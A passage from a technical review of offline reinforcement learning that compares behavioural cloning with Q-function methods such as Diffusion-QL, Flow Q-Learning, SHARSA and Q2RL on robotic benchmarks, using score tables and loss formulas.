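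Ding attributes the improvement to the mixture of policies in the logs. The mixture explains why a Gaussian fits badly, but it doesn't fully explain why the consistency clone scores 99.7 on Hopper's medium-replay log, whose policies average about 15. One possibility is that policies that stay upright produce longer episodes, so most of the transitions in the log come from better policies.

Adding a Q-function to the same policy classes still raises the score. Like TD3+BC, Diffusion-QL and Consistency-AC (consistency actor-critic) train a policy on a Q-value term plus a cloning loss, but they use a more flexible generative policy. The cloning loss keeps the policy close to the logged actions. Liang and colleagues collect the published scores of both methods.

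| Policy class | Walking robots: clone | Walking robots: with Q-function | Kitchen: clone | Kitchen: with Q-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (IQL) | 51.9 | 77.0 | 38.4 | 53.3 |
| Diffusion (Diffusion-QL) | 76.3 | 87.9 | 61.1 | 69.0 |
| Consistency (Consistency-AC) | 69.7 | 85.1 | 30.4 | 45.3 |

Adding a Q-function raises the score on the walking robots by 25 points for a Gaussian clone, but by 12 for a diffusion clone and 15 for a consistency clone. These scores come from different papers with different tuning, and the tuning differences are large enough to affect the comparison. When Ding picked the diffusion clone's best checkpoint by testing it in the simulator, its average rose from 76.3 to 82.4, about half of the 12 points that the Q-function added.

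Liang and colleagues report that their method, MoMa QL, scores 95.5 on the walking robots with Q-learning and 89.8 with cloning alone, a difference of less than six points. The cloning score is hard to accept. On HalfCheetah's medium log, the clone gets 69.9, although the logged policies average about 41 and no other clone in the table passes 46. Two of its nine scores are also identical to those of the full method.

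### Flow policies with a Q-function

Since 2025, many offline methods have used flow matching, a simpler relative of diffusion. *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) starts from a behavioural clone trained with flow matching. Each training example combines a random noise value $x^0$, a logged action $x^1$ and a random time $t$ between 0 and 1 into the mixture $x^t = (1-t)x^0 + t x^1$. A network learns to predict the direction $x^1 - x^0$ from $x^t$, $t$ and the state. For noise of 0.5, a logged action of −0.3 and $t = 0.25$, the mixture is 0.3 and the direction is −0.8. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps.

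Raising the Q-value of such a policy directly would mean sending gradients back through every one of those steps, which is slow and often unstable. Flow Q-learning (FQL) avoids this by leaving the flow clone alone and training another network, $\mu_\omega(s,z)$, that turns noise $z$ into an action in one step. Its loss is

$$-Q\big(s,\mu_\omega(s,z)\big) + \alpha\,\big\|\mu_\omega(s,z) - \mu_\theta(s,z)\big\|^2,$$

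where $\mu_\theta(s,z)$ is the clone's action for the same noise. The deployed policy is the one-step network.

The squared term keeps FQL close to the logged behaviour. TD3+BC pulls its single action towards the logged average, whereas FQL pulls the action for each noise value towards the clone's action for the same noise. A noise sample that the clone turns into "left" therefore stays near "left" while the Q-function adjusts the action. Park, Li and Levine show that the term is an upper bound on the squared Wasserstein distance between FQL's policy and the clone, so it accounts for how far apart two actions are. As $\alpha$ grows, FQL approaches a one-step copy of the flow clone.

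Most tests of these methods now use OGBench, a set of long robotic tasks with sparse rewards. *Q-Flow* (2026) reports an average gain of 10.6 points over FQL on OGBench, and 31 points on the benchmark's giant AntMaze. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents bootstrapped flow Q-learning, which also generates actions in a single step. This method averages 68 on six OGBench tasks, compared with 47 for FQL and 63 for SORL-8, which takes several steps.

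These numbers rank offline RL methods against each other, so they don't show how well a flow clone would do without rewards. The robotic hand tasks allow a rough estimate. On the two pen logs from human demonstrations and cloned policies, bootstrapped flow Q-learning scored 82 and 75, while Ding's diffusion clone scored 61.1 and 57.6. The gain averages about 19 points, although the scores come from different papers and policy classes. Over all 12 hand logs in Liang and colleagues' table, a plain clone averages 48.3, FQL 51.6 and IQL 53.4. The methods score nearly the same on the door and relocation tasks, so the hand benchmark as a whole leaves little to gain from rewards.

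*Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses flow matching for the critic and tests two ways of extracting a policy from its values, an FQL-style actor and best-of-$N$ sampling from a clone. Both require a cloned policy. The paper finds both competitive but does not claim that its critic beats existing methods everywhere.

### Shorter horizons and longer actions

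Another group of methods is designed to make the values more accurate on long tasks, where errors accumulate over successive backups. If every backup adds an error of $\epsilon$, the total can approach $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $1{,}000\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.999$. If the target instead sums 50 logged rewards before using the next value estimate, each backup multiplies the old error by $\gamma^{50} = 0.951$, and the total stays near $20\epsilon$. The drawback is that the target then reflects all 50 logged actions, including the bad ones.

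*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) combines such targets with a two-level policy in a method called SHARSA. A high-level flow clone proposes $N$ states that the agent could reach some steps later, and SHARSA picks the one with the highest Q-value. A low-level flow clone then generates actions to reach that state. Both levels imitate the log, and the values come from SARSA, so SHARSA makes one step of improvement on the logged policy.

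The rewards affect only the choice among the $N$ proposals. At $N = 1$, SHARSA is a two-level flow clone, which would be the right baseline for measuring the gain from the value function. The method is easier to tune than most offline RL methods, because cloning and SARSA both have few sensitive settings.

Action chunking shortens the horizon differently. The policy commits to a sequence of several actions and the Q-function scores the whole sequence, so one backup covers several steps without crediting the policy with actions it didn't choose. However, sequences are harder to evaluate than single actions because the log covers a much smaller share of the possibilities. For an arm with seven joints, a chunk of five actions has 35 numbers.

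This problem appears in *Q-Flow*'s comparison under a stronger training protocol. The method beat the best baseline by 2.7 points on average, but it struggled on two manipulation tasks, a large puzzle and one with two cubes. According to the paper, this is probably because it is difficult to assign accurate values to chunks. On these tasks, as on AntMaze with SARSA, better extraction would not help much until the values improve.

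### Values taken from a clone

Q2RL, which extracts a Q-function from a cloned policy, shows the largest gains over its own clone, but these gains come from online training. Dodeja and colleagues report its success rates after 300,000 to 500,000 online steps in simulation.

| Task | Clone | Q2RL |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 69% | 91% |
| Pen | 90% | 93% |
| Door | 50% | 87% |
| Can | 60% | 85% |
| Square | 58% | 81% |

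On real robots, the success rate rose to 1.4 times the clone's for inserting a peg, 2 times for sorting parts into a tray and 3.75 times for assembling pipes.

Q2RL uses a cloning term with a weight of 0.1 to 0.3 to stay near the clone. Dodeja and colleagues found that starting the critic from the clone's values gave about the same performance as starting it from random values, as long as Q2RL could choose between the clone and the learned policy at each step. They kept the clone's values because a robot that starts near the clone behaves more safely.
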